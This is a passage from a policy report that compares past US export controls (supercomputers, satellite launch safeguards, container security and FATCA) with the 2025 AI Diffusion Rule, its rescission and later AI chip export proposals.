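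The refusal held India back in the most powerful computers but helped create a competitor in less powerful ones. The same trade-off has returned with Chinese AI chips. By 1996 Washington had relaxed its rules and Cray was selling in India again.

### How faster chips overtook the thresholds

The rules defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the TPP measure for AI chips. From 1991 the United States and Japan used a threshold of 195 MTOPS, which the Clinton administration raised to 2,000 in 1993. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was 30 to 60 times above the 1991 threshold, reaching 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

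Faster processors weakened the controls, and users also learned to join cheap workstations into a cluster that did the work of one large machine. Johnston recounts that an industry association compared upgrading a mid-range workstation to playing with "a Lego set". A cluster needs no resident engineer from the American supplier, and its owner can buy spare parts from a catalogue. The conditions that had given the supplier control over a site therefore became less effective, as did the performance threshold. An advisory group writing for the National Academies had already judged fixed thresholds obsolete in 1991.

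The loosening strained the arrangement with Japan. Japan protested that Washington had raised the 1993 limit without its agreement, and accepted only 1,500. In a later round, Washington pressed Japan to loosen the controls it had recruited Japan to uphold. The State Department considered ending the accord unless Japan accepted an "acceptable" level, according to a memo that the Wisconsin Project obtained.

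In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed no licence to sell to Western Europe and Japan. For the third tier, which included China, India and Russia, they needed one for computers above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) if the buyer was a military user, and above 7,000 MTOPS for any buyer. A senator told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998 that individual licences for supercomputers had fallen by almost 90 percent afterwards. Supporters could reasonably argue that the reform was meant to do this, since computers of this speed would soon be widely available.

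Then American computers turned up in weapons laboratories. After being refused computers for nuclear work, Russia reportedly evaded the rules to get 16 IBM machines into Arzamas-16, its main bomb design centre. After two years of talks, it moved them to a nearby commercial centre but never sent them back. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military institute in Changsha through a Hong Kong distributor and was later returned to the United States.

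In 1997 Congress required an inspection after every export of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. China allowed no such visits until 1998, and critics found the visits patchy afterwards. McLoughlin and Fergusson report a backlog of about 700 inspections by January 2002. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to control, because Congress had tied the inspections to a fixed threshold that became outdated.

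Multilateral controls weakened too. CoCom closed in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on whom to embargo. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, share control lists and information, but no member can veto another's sale, and one member may make a sale that another has refused.

The thresholds changed repeatedly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) was the sixth presidential revision and abolished the second tier. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS and deleted the section on high-performance computers.

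As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still required site security plans for third-tier countries. The wording has lasted for decades, though it now covers a much smaller share of the world's computing. A later standard version, in the Bureau's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, has 15 points. It keeps the restrictions on certain nationals, the short-notice inspections and the ban on unapproved remote access. It also still requires logs, now for two years, but no longer requires resident supplier staff.

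### Technology safeguards agreements

An American satellite sent to a foreign launch site counts as an export, even if it leaves for orbit a few weeks later. The host country's engineers need to know only its weight, shape and connections to mount it on a rocket. A technology safeguards agreement is a treaty-level promise from the host government to prevent them from learning how the satellite works.

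The standard clauses create a segregated area at the launch site. People approved by the United States control the entrance, issue the badges and watch the hardware day and night. Containers arrive sealed, and local customs officers do not open them on their own. Under a control plan that the US government approves in advance, the companies may share the data needed to fit the satellite and rocket together, but not design or manufacturing know-how. If a launch fails, the host country helps recover American debris and returns it without studying it.

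| Host | Signed | American hardware on site | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1988 and 1993 | Satellites, for Chinese rockets | American-built satellites stopped flying from China after 1999 |
| Brazil | 2000 | Rockets and satellites | Never took effect |
| Brazil | 2019 | Rockets and satellites | In force since December 2019 |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | Rockets and satellites | First American launch attempt in January 2023 |
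| Australia | 2023 | Rockets and satellites | In force since July 2024 |

The core terms of these agreements barely change from one text to the next, though the additions vary, so they are a better example of a template than anything in the supercomputer case. China also signed a separate trade agreement in 1989 that protected American rocket companies rather than secrets, by limiting how many foreign satellites China could launch and requiring it to charge fair prices.

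### The Chinese launch failures

In December 1992 and January 1995, Chinese rockets failed while carrying satellites built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another veered off course seconds after lift-off and crashed near a village, destroying a satellite built by Loral. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover the next flights. Hughes engineers, and then a review committee led by Loral, studied the failures and discussed their findings with the Chinese.

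In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. The Cox report, published in declassified form in May 1999, concluded that Loral and Hughes had passed on technical information without a licence, and that the information could make Chinese rockets, and potentially missiles, more reliable. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

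The clauses protected the satellite on the ground, but much of the damage the committee alleged happened in meetings after the satellite had been destroyed. The companies had strong commercial reasons to help, and no government monitor was present to intervene.

The committee found weak supervision at the launch sites as well. Some launches in the mid-1990s went ahead without a Defense Department monitor. The satellite companies hired the private guards, who were badly placed to stop a launch that their employer needed to happen on time. Congress moved satellites back under the stricter arms export rules from March 1999 and required Defense Department monitors at the companies' expense.

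McLoughlin and Fergusson call the report important "if controversial". Later in 1999, a Stanford University group that included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticised its evidence and wording. The dispute was sharpest over nuclear espionage and how much Chinese missiles had benefited. The finding about absent monitors depends much less on those questions.

### Brazil's objection

Brazil's launch site at Alcântara lies about two degrees south of the equator, where the Earth's spin gives a rocket the most extra speed. American companies were interested in using the site, and Brazil and the United States signed a safeguards agreement in April 2000. Brazil's Congress never approved it.

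Opponents disliked the closed areas of the Brazilian base, which Brazilian officials would need American badges to enter. The agreement also set conditions that went well beyond guarding hardware. Brazil could not spend its launch income on developing its own large rockets. It could not accept significant money or equipment for the site from countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, a suppliers' group that Brazil had joined in 1995. This rule applied to China, which was Brazil's partner in building satellites but not a member of the group. Brazil also had to conclude similar safeguards agreements with other governments whose companies took part in launches, which would spread the American template to more countries.

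In 2001 the lower house's foreign affairs committee, working from a report by the opposition deputy Waldir Pires, attached reservations to these terms. The government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, which took office in 2003, did not pursue the agreement.

President Jair Bolsonaro's government signed a new version of the agreement in March 2019, and both houses approved it that autumn. Brazil could now spend launch income on its space programme, though still not on the rockets and missiles in the regime's most restricted category. The new version kept the segregated areas and American badges. Opponents again raised concerns about sovereignty and the fate of the quilombola communities near the base, who are descendants of people who had escaped slavery.

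The edits to the agreement helped, but Brazil's circumstances had changed more than the text. An explosion at Alcântara in 2003 had killed 21 people and crippled the national rocket programme that the old spending clause threatened. A joint venture with Ukraine had collapsed in 2015 without a launch. Ministers argued that most commercial satellites contain American parts, so the site would have almost no customers without an agreement. Bolsonaro wanted closer ties with Washington in any case. Launch business has been slow to arrive. The first private company to launch from Alcântara after the agreement was a South Korean one, which flew a test rocket in March 2023.

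Britain and Australia accepted the standard clauses with far less argument. Both were close military allies that already handled American secrets under similar rules, and neither had a large rocket programme to protect, so their consent is weaker evidence than Brazil's that the clauses appeal to other countries. Virgin Orbit launched the first American rocket under the British agreement from Cornwall in January 2023, but it failed to reach orbit.

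## Port inspection and tax reporting agreements

The launch-site agreements carried the same clauses from country to country, but no international body ever adopted them. International bodies did adopt world standards based on two other American programmes, each within about four years. In 2002 the United States began stationing customs officers in foreign ports, and in 2010 it passed a law pressing foreign banks to report their American customers. It dealt with one government at a time in both cases. Its leverage came from controlling access to its own ports and financial markets, not from selling anything.

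### American officers in foreign ports

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear or radiological weapon in a shipping container. About 7 million containers reached US seaports in 2002, and finding a bomb after it arrived would have been too late. In January 2002 the US Customs Service, now part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), announced the Container Security Initiative (CSI), which moved inspection to the port of departure.

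Four or five American officers went to each port. A CBP computer system gave US-bound containers a risk score based on their cargo papers, and the officers asked the local customs service to examine the suspicious ones, though they could not compel it to. Local officials ran the X-ray or gamma-ray scan and opened the container if the image worried them.

U.S. Customs made a separate arrangement with each government, using common wording, according to *Container Security* (2003), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The arrangements were non-binding. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008), a host port needed regular and substantial container traffic to the United States, customs staff able to examine cargo, and scanners and radiation detectors. It also had to commit to an automated system for identifying risky cargo, share intelligence with the United States,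 fix weaknesses in its security and act against corrupt employees.

In return, containers checked abroad would normally skip a second security inspection on arrival. Most of the screening took place while they were already waiting on the dock. Member ports might also resume trade sooner after an attack. Host governments gained the right to post their own officers in American ports, but GAO's second 2008 report, also titled *Supply Chain Security*, found that only Canada and Japan, out of 33 participating countries, had done so by July of that year.

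Customs approached the 20 busiest ports first, because they shipped two-thirds of all US-bound containers. The Netherlands, Belgium and France signed within four days of one another in June 2002. After a year, 15 governments had agreed to admit officers at 24 ports. China agreed in principle in October 2002 and signed a declaration covering Shanghai and Shenzhen in July 2003, according to the trade news site Marine Link (2003). The programme operated in 4 ports in fiscal year 2002, 26 in 2004 and 58 in 2007, when 86 percent of US-bound containers passed through a participating port.

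At Rotterdam, the first European port to receive a team, Dutch customs collected paper cargo lists at 40 different places, and Dutch law barred officials from removing the lists from some of them. This left the American team without the information it needed to screen some cargo. US Customs therefore sped up work on its 24-Hour Rule, which makes shipping lines send their cargo lists to the United States a day before loading. The rule covers every foreign port, including those outside CSI, so even if a government refused American officers, its exporters still had to supply the data.

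Outside Canada, ports that joined inspected few containers at first. By May 2003 the teams had screened more than 606,000 containers and hosts had inspected 2,091, all but 69 of them in Canada. Inspections reached almost 137,000 in fiscal year 2007, when hosts carried out about 96 percent of American requests. Hosts refused fewer than 400 requests outright, and most of the others that went unmet failed for logistical reasons, such as the container already being on the ship.

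CBP could count inspections, but it had little basis for saying whether one would find a bomb. GAO looked at 18 ports, which were not a representative sample. At six of them the host restricted American officers from watching scans or seeing the images, and at four it banned their hand-held radiation detectors. CBP had also set no minimum technical standard for the hosts' scanners.

### The European Commission's objection

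By the end of January 2003, eight of the European Union's 15 member states had signed on their own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered this illegal because it was responsible for negotiating customs matters with outside countries. It had opened legal proceedings against Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany on 20 December 2002, and it sent warning letters to Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in April 2003.

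The Commission also complained on commercial grounds. Its spokesman said the signing ports now had an advantage over others in traffic to the United States, according to Agence Europe's *Commission addresses letters of notice to four member states*. This is good evidence that staying out put ports at a disadvantage, because the Commission was trying to stop the deals. It also helps explain why governments moved so fast, since Antwerp and Le Havre risked losing business to Rotterdam once it had joined.

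The civil liberties group Statewatch accused Washington of targeting governments one by one. In *EU member states by-pass Commission to give US access to containers* (2003), Statewatch's editor complained that nobody had published the details of the agreements. The group also said there was no reciprocity, which was an overstatement because partner governments could post officers in American ports, though few thought it worth doing. European customs officials later told GAO that if every government posted officers abroad, each port would fill up with foreign inspectors.

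The Commission then negotiated its own agreement, which the two sides signed in April 2004. It extended their existing customs agreement to container security and called for the prompt expansion of CSI throughout the European Community. American officers stayed in the ports, but the Commission gained a say over the terms. It obtained equal treatment for ports and a promise of common standards for assessing risk and inspecting cargo. An accompanying Council decision required member states to give notice before negotiating their own arrangements with Washington, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2004). In November the two sides set minimum requirements for any European port that wanted to join.

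### The SAFE framework

The international version was also taking shape in June 2002, the month the first European governments signed. That month the G8 leaders called for a better worldwide system of container security, and the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services, set up a task force. By 2003 the task force had produced voluntary guidelines and a list of 27 pieces of information for identifying risky cargo.

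Kunio Mikuriya explains in *Supply Chain Security* that guidelines were not enough because each customs service could apply them differently or ignore them, and trade associations wanted one international standard instead of many incompatible national rules. In 2004 the United States and 11 other WCO members began turning the guidelines into standards, which the WCO's council adopted in June 2005 as the SAFE Framework. Mikuriya was a senior WCO official and had reason to present the framework favourably, but it is easy to believe that companies wanted a single standard.

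SAFE has 11 standards for cooperation between customs services and six for dealings with companies. Customs services should collect electronic cargo data early, score it for risk and use scanners where available. Companies that secure their own operations can become "authorised economic operators" and face fewer inspections, an idea taken from another American programme.

The SAFE framework left out the most intrusive part of CSI, the stationing of US customs officers in other countries. Under SAFE, an exporting country inspects risky cargo at the reasonable request of the importing country, and no foreign officers need to be present. American officials saw this as a possible way to bring some of their teams home. Governments that would have disliked hosting US officers could adopt the rest without much difficulty.

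By July 2008, 154 of the WCO's 173 members had signed letters saying they intended to apply SAFE. Signing a letter took little effort, and of the 111 countries in the WCO's assistance programme, 104 had completed an assessment of what they lacked, 65 had begun making changes, and one had reached the final monitoring stage. Governments' own rules are more persuasive evidence. *The Customs Supply Chain Security Paradigm and 9/11* (Ireland, 2011) lists an advance filing rule in Japan from 2007, a Chinese rule from 2009 requiring cargo lists 24 hours before loading, and an EU system from 2011. These rules covered the countries' own trade, including cargo that never went near the United States.

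The United States nearly undermined SAFE, the standard it had promoted. In 2007 Congress required every US-bound container to be scanned at a foreign port by 2012, although under SAFE customs services are supposed to concentrate on risky containers. European and WCO officials objected that tired staff would look less carefully at each image. Some companies saw less reason to join a trusted-trader scheme if their containers would be scanned regardless. The Department of Homeland Security extended the deadline in 2012 and kept extending it. SAFE remained in place, and the WCO issued a new edition in 2025.

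### A tax on banks that did not report

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities and paid $780 million. Congress responded the next year with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). It required banks and investment funds around the world to identify their American customers and report them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A bank that refused would lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States, such as interest on American bonds. The penalty applied to the bank's own investments as well as those it held for customers, so a bank could not avoid it just by dropping its American customers.

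The law relied on each bank signing a contract with the IRS. In much of Europe, privacy or bank secrecy laws prohibited the required reports, so banks had to either break the law at home or pay the penalty. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom worked out an alternative with the US Treasury, which published a model agreement in July 2012 and a second version that November.

Under Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, which Switzerland and Japan chose, the government removes legal obstacles and its banks report directly to the IRS. Either way, banks that follow the rules avoid the 30 percent penalty. An annex sets out how banks search their records for signs of an American customer, such as a US birthplace, address or telephone number. They can skip individuals' existing accounts worth $50,000 or less. For other accounts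 they identify as American, they report the holder's name, address and tax number, along with the account's balance and income.

The models also protected governments that signed early. If a later partner with the same obligations got better terms on how the rules applied to its banks, the earlier partner would automatically get them too. The Emirates' nuclear agreement has a weaker version of this promise that entitles the country only to consultations.

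Britain signed first, in September 2012. Many governments were still negotiating as the penalty's start date of 1 July 2014 approached, so the US Treasury began to count agreements that were settled in substance but unsigned. Its list eventually grew to more than 110 jurisdictions. China reached an agreement in substance in June 2014 but had still not signed a decade later. The United States suspended talks with Russia because of its annexation of Crimea, and Russia then passed a law allowing its banks to report on their own so that they would not have to pay the 30 percent penalty.

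Enforcement was much weaker than the threat. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it. Many bank reports lacked valid taxpayer numbers, so they were hard to match with tax returns.

Under most Model 1 agreements, the United States agrees to provide information in return, but less than it receives. It reports interest and some other American income paid to the partner's residents, but it does not report their account balances or identify the foreign owners of shell companies. In the agreements, the US government acknowledges the need for equal exchange and commits to supporting legislation for it, but Congress has never passed such legislation.

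### The Common Reporting Standard

Once banks had built systems to find American taxpayers, other governments could ask them to find their own taxpayers too. A 2011 EU directive also encouraged wider exchange, because a member state that gave wider tax cooperation to an outside country could not refuse the same to another member state that wanted it. In April 2013 the five governments behind Model 1 announced a trial exchange among themselves. The G20 backed automatic exchange that year, and in 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that already wrote international tax rules, published the Common Reporting Standard.

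The OECD reused much of Model 1, including its classes of financial institution, its procedures for searching accounts and its system of reporting through the home tax authority. It replaced citizenship with tax residence, since almost no other country taxes citizens who live abroad, and dropped the $50,000 minimum for individuals. It also left out the 30 percent penalty. Instead, governments review one another's compliance, and the EU can blacklist uncooperative countries. In October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed an agreement to exchange data, and exchanges began in 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

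The United States has not joined the common reporting standard, on the grounds that it has FATCA. Foreigners can therefore keep money in American accounts with less risk that their own tax office will find out. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage tested for this in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020), using data on bank deposits held abroad. Deposits in offshore centres fell by more than a tenth after those centres adopted the standard, while the United States appeared to become more attractive. Still, the standard has succeeded without American membership, which is strong evidence that it no longer depends on American pressure. Governments collect the data because they want to tax their own residents.

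### Ports, banks and chip buyers

The tax terms spread partly because the model agreement was published. Any finance ministry, as well as the OECD, could read it, see what other governments had accepted and start from a finished draft. The port arrangements shared common wording but were less open, so the WCO had to write its own public version. The chip agreements with the Gulf states are largely unpublished, which makes them harder to copy.

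The WCO and the OECD already had members, staff and earlier agreements to build on. Chip controls have no obvious equivalent body, since CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. Both the WCO and the OECD also made reciprocity more useful than Washington had: a customs service could request an inspection abroad without stationing anyone there, and a tax office received data on its own residents. A rule that denies American chips to Chinese companies offers much less to a government that has no dispute with China.

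These agreements differ most from AI chip controls in how hard they were to refuse. A port could not redirect cargo meant for American customers to another country, and a bank could not buy US government bonds without dealing with the US financial system. A data centre operator that objects to American conditions may be able to buy Chinese chips, even if they are worse. The United States could also apply pressure to every new container and every interest payment, whereas its leverage over a chip buyer depends on the buyer wanting to order more chips.

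## The 2025 attempt at one rule for every country

FATCA began as an American law, but it worked abroad only after five European governments had negotiated a model agreement with the US Treasury. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to set worldwide terms for AI chips without first negotiating such an agreement. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended a licence requirement from about 40 countries to every country, then exempted the buyers BIS considered safe. Any government could look up how many chips its companies could buy and how to get more. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS dropped the rule before then.

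### Three tiers of countries

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could import AI chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

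The bottom tier was country group D:5 plus Macau, where the existing near-ban stayed in place. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states. As under the older rules, the location of a company's headquarters also counted, so an Indian firm's data centre in Germany could not use the German exemption.

BIS gave two tests for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and its firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The second test was so broad that a government in the middle tier could not tell from it what to change to move up.

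### The caps in chips

The rule set its limits in TPP. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, they come to the following:

| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with full credit for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Validated operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
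| Validated operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The figures are so close to round numbers that officials probably chose the number of H100s first and converted it.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. BIS could as much as double the cap if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests, but the rule included no model text for these assurances. A company that wanted to exceed the cap was supposed to give BIS the contact details of foreign officials to talk to, so exports above the original cap still depended on diplomacy.

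Validated operators were data centre companies that BIS had vetted in advance. A "national" operator could come from any country outside the bottom tier. It had its own limit in each country where BIS approved it, separate from the national cap, and a country could host several operators. Two national operators could together have held chips equivalent to 640,000 H100s by 2027 in a country with a cap of 49,900. BIS set the limits to keep each operator about 12 months behind the cluster size BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

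"Universal" status was open only to companies from top-tier countries. One authorisation would let them build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 of them in India.

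### The security baseline

To become validated, an operator had to disclose to the American government its dealings with government or military bodies in D:5 countries. It also had to report any stake held by an entity based in one of those countries, and any similar debt owed to one. The only exception was for investments under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed authorisation. Universal operators had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new site.

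The cybersecurity baseline relied on FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. Foreign companies would have had to meet a standard that the US government wrote for its own suppliers. Three paragraphs of the security list were not due to apply until January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule.

The same three paragraphs governed the storage of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which someone would have to steal to copy it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would normally refuse one outside the top tier. Companies from the top tier could move weights to their own sites in most countries if they met the security conditions. Published models were exempt, and so were unpublished models no more capable than the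 best published one.

This control also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on chips subject to American rules. If a company in Abu Dhabi had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to India. None of the supercomputer conditions had extended in this way to what the buyer made with the machine.

### The case for a worldwide rule

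Training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, and Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. BIS reasoned that a worldwide licence requirement would show it where large quantities were going and let it attach conditions before the chips were shipped. Keeping most of the world about a generation behind would also give developers time to study each generation's risks and build safeguards before the largest clusters spread.

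In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule was also meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. That aim goes well beyond stopping diversion. A validated operator in Warsaw that guarded every chip perfectly would still have had to stay a year behind. Other countries had much less reason to accept this restriction as proper security practice than to accept the guards and customer checks.

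The AI developer Anthropic backed the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), calling it essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so its interests differed from those of the companies that objected most.

### What the chip makers got right

A month before the compliance date, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, asked the government to reconsider the rule. It complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and doubted that the agency had the staff to enforce it.

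One objection to the rule was that it gave India and Luxembourg the same cap, which works out to about 34 H100s per million people in India and more than 70,000 per million in Luxembourg. But validated operators were exempt from the cap, so India could have had far more chips if its companies passed the vetting. The objection holds for buyers who could not pass an intensive review, and nobody knew how quickly BIS would carry out those reviews.

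The association also warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole cap. This was a danger at first, since one big buyer could buy 49,900 H100s. It would have mattered less once the largest cloud companies had universal status, because BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap. But under the vetting rules, a cloud company from a middle-tier country could never get universal status, however good its security was, and would have had to compete with American companies that had it.

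Another complaint was that chips passing through several countries during manufacture would count against the caps repeatedly. The rule largely prevented this by exempting shipments for development, production and storage. But the exemption did not cover repairs, and the association was right that this omission would have meant needless paperwork.

Its argument against fixed thresholds was stronger. Some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP within two years. If chips were four times as powerful as an H100, the national cap would cover only about 12,500 of them and the small-order exemption about 425. BIS had built an eightfold increase into the validated operators' limits, but the national cap was to stay the same until the end of 2027. Supercomputer thresholds had become outdated in the same way.

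The association's broadest claim was that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. It pointed to the overseas expansion of Alibaba's cloud business and to a Huawei data centre in Egypt. The rule never applied, so there is no record of what buyers would have done. In 2025 the buyers the caps would have hit hardest were probably the least likely to switch, because large training clusters depend on fast links between chips. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that users criticised Huawei's chips for poor links. Buyers with modest needs could more realistically have switched to Chinese chips, but they could also have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The association's claim becomes stronger as Chinese chips improve.

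### Allies in the middle tier

The association wrote that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle tier. The actual number was 19, including Poland, Czechia, Portugal and the Baltic states. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in that tier.

BIS had already put Poland, Czechia and India in group A:5, and the association asked why the agency needed a separate list. BIS never explained what Poland lacked that Spain had. This seems the most damaging objection to the rule as a way of setting norms. Governments had met the conditions for America's best export group, and BIS then put them in a lower group on a new list drawn up without them.

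The European Commission argued that EU countries should be able to buy AI chips without limits because they were an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the rule would "undermine U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The claim of no risk went too far, because smugglers can set up companies in allied countries too, and BIS thought some risk remained even in allies with strong export controls. But that reasoning applied to Germany as much as to Poland. Treating EU members differently also fitted badly with the single market, in which goods move freely between them. A German company reselling chips to a Polish one would have needed an American licence or an exemption.

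Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Chip makers also opposed the rule, saying that universal status would favour a few large cloud companies. Microsoft was an obvious candidate for that status, so its opposition carries somewhat more weight than theirs, although the rule would also have limited where Microsoft could build.

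### Non-enforcement and rescission

In mid-May 2025, just before the compliance date, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that the agency promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected to the burden on companies and the harm of giving partners "second-tier" status. The administration planned to negotiate country by country instead. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and within hours Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia.

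At the same time, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips, the Chinese alternative, had probably been made in breach of American export rules, and that companies using them anywhere in the world risked penalties.

The rule remained in the code of regulations for another year and a half. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of countries that had given assurances was still empty in July 2025. The empty list is weak evidence about whether governments would have signed, since they had only four months before the reward for signing disappeared. The duties of validated operators were still in the code in August 2026. Morrison Foerster describes continuing doubt about which parts were still valid, especially those that restated older guidance.

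BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, this removed the worldwide licence requirement, the top-tier and small-order exemptions, the data centre validation programme, and the control on model weights, including its extension to models trained abroad. BIS kept the exemption for chip manufacturing and added narrower controls on certain countries and on remote access.

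WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the old limit for small orders. The two are not directly comparable, because the old limit applied to everything one buyer purchased in a year, whoever its customers were, while the new one applies only to remote use by restricted companies.

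### The draft of March 2026

Before that, the Trump administration had come close to a worldwide rule of its own. On 26 February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. Reuters saw a document describing the plan and reported on it in early March.

*US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes a draft under which even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to accept software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The draft also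 provided for site visits.

Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval for exports to anywhere in the world. Exports to Germany and Japan, which the Biden rule had mostly exempted, could therefore have needed licences. Even so, the department called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf deals. Thresholds based on the number of chips would also have limited computing power only loosely, because 100,000 new chips can do several times the work of 100,000 older ones.

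The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An American official told Reuters that the discussions had all been preliminary, but according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the department had submitted the draft as a final rule. A former official quoted by Karen Freifeld of Reuters thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to balance AI dominance and national security. Three days after the withdrawal, the Department of Commerce (2026) invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. The draft's worldwide terms did not take effect, and the November rule contained no comparable scale of allowances.

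### What access would have cost

Suppose Poland had wanted 80,000 H100s. Under the Biden rule, its companies could have expected licences for the first 49,900 without any promise from the government. For the rest, the government would have had to negotiate assurances, or a data centre company could have sought validation and received a limit of 100,000 by the end of 2025. Under the 2026 draft, the government would have had to give assurances for the order, but would not yet have had to invest.

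The difference was larger for 250,000 chips. Under the Biden rule, Poland could have obtained them through validated operators, and a single operator could have held that many by the end of 2026. The rule did not require Poland to spend money in the United States. The draft could have required investment, but the reported terms did not specify an amount, so Poland would have had to negotiate to find out how much. It might have got its chips sooner under the draft, which had no reported national cap.

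The Biden rule was much clearer about quantities and what companies had to do. Both designs left the wording of government assurances to later talks. After the draft was withdrawn, a government that wanted to know what a large order would require of it had little to go by except the Gulf agreements, which were largely unpublished.

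## The chip agreements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are a fair test of whether the United States applies the same chip terms to similar countries. All three are wealthy neighbouring monarchies with cheap energy and American forces on their soil, and the 2023 rules required licences for AI chip exports to each of them. If BIS had a standard set of conditions for friendly buyers, it would have had little reason to vary them among the three. The UAE was the first to agree terms, and those terms have already changed more than once.

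### Microsoft and the 2024 assurance agreement

G42 is the Emirates' main AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud business. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. American officials distrusted G42 because of its ties to Chinese companies, especially Huawei. Around 2024, G42 told members of Congress that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese holdings. The promise to drop Huawei allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

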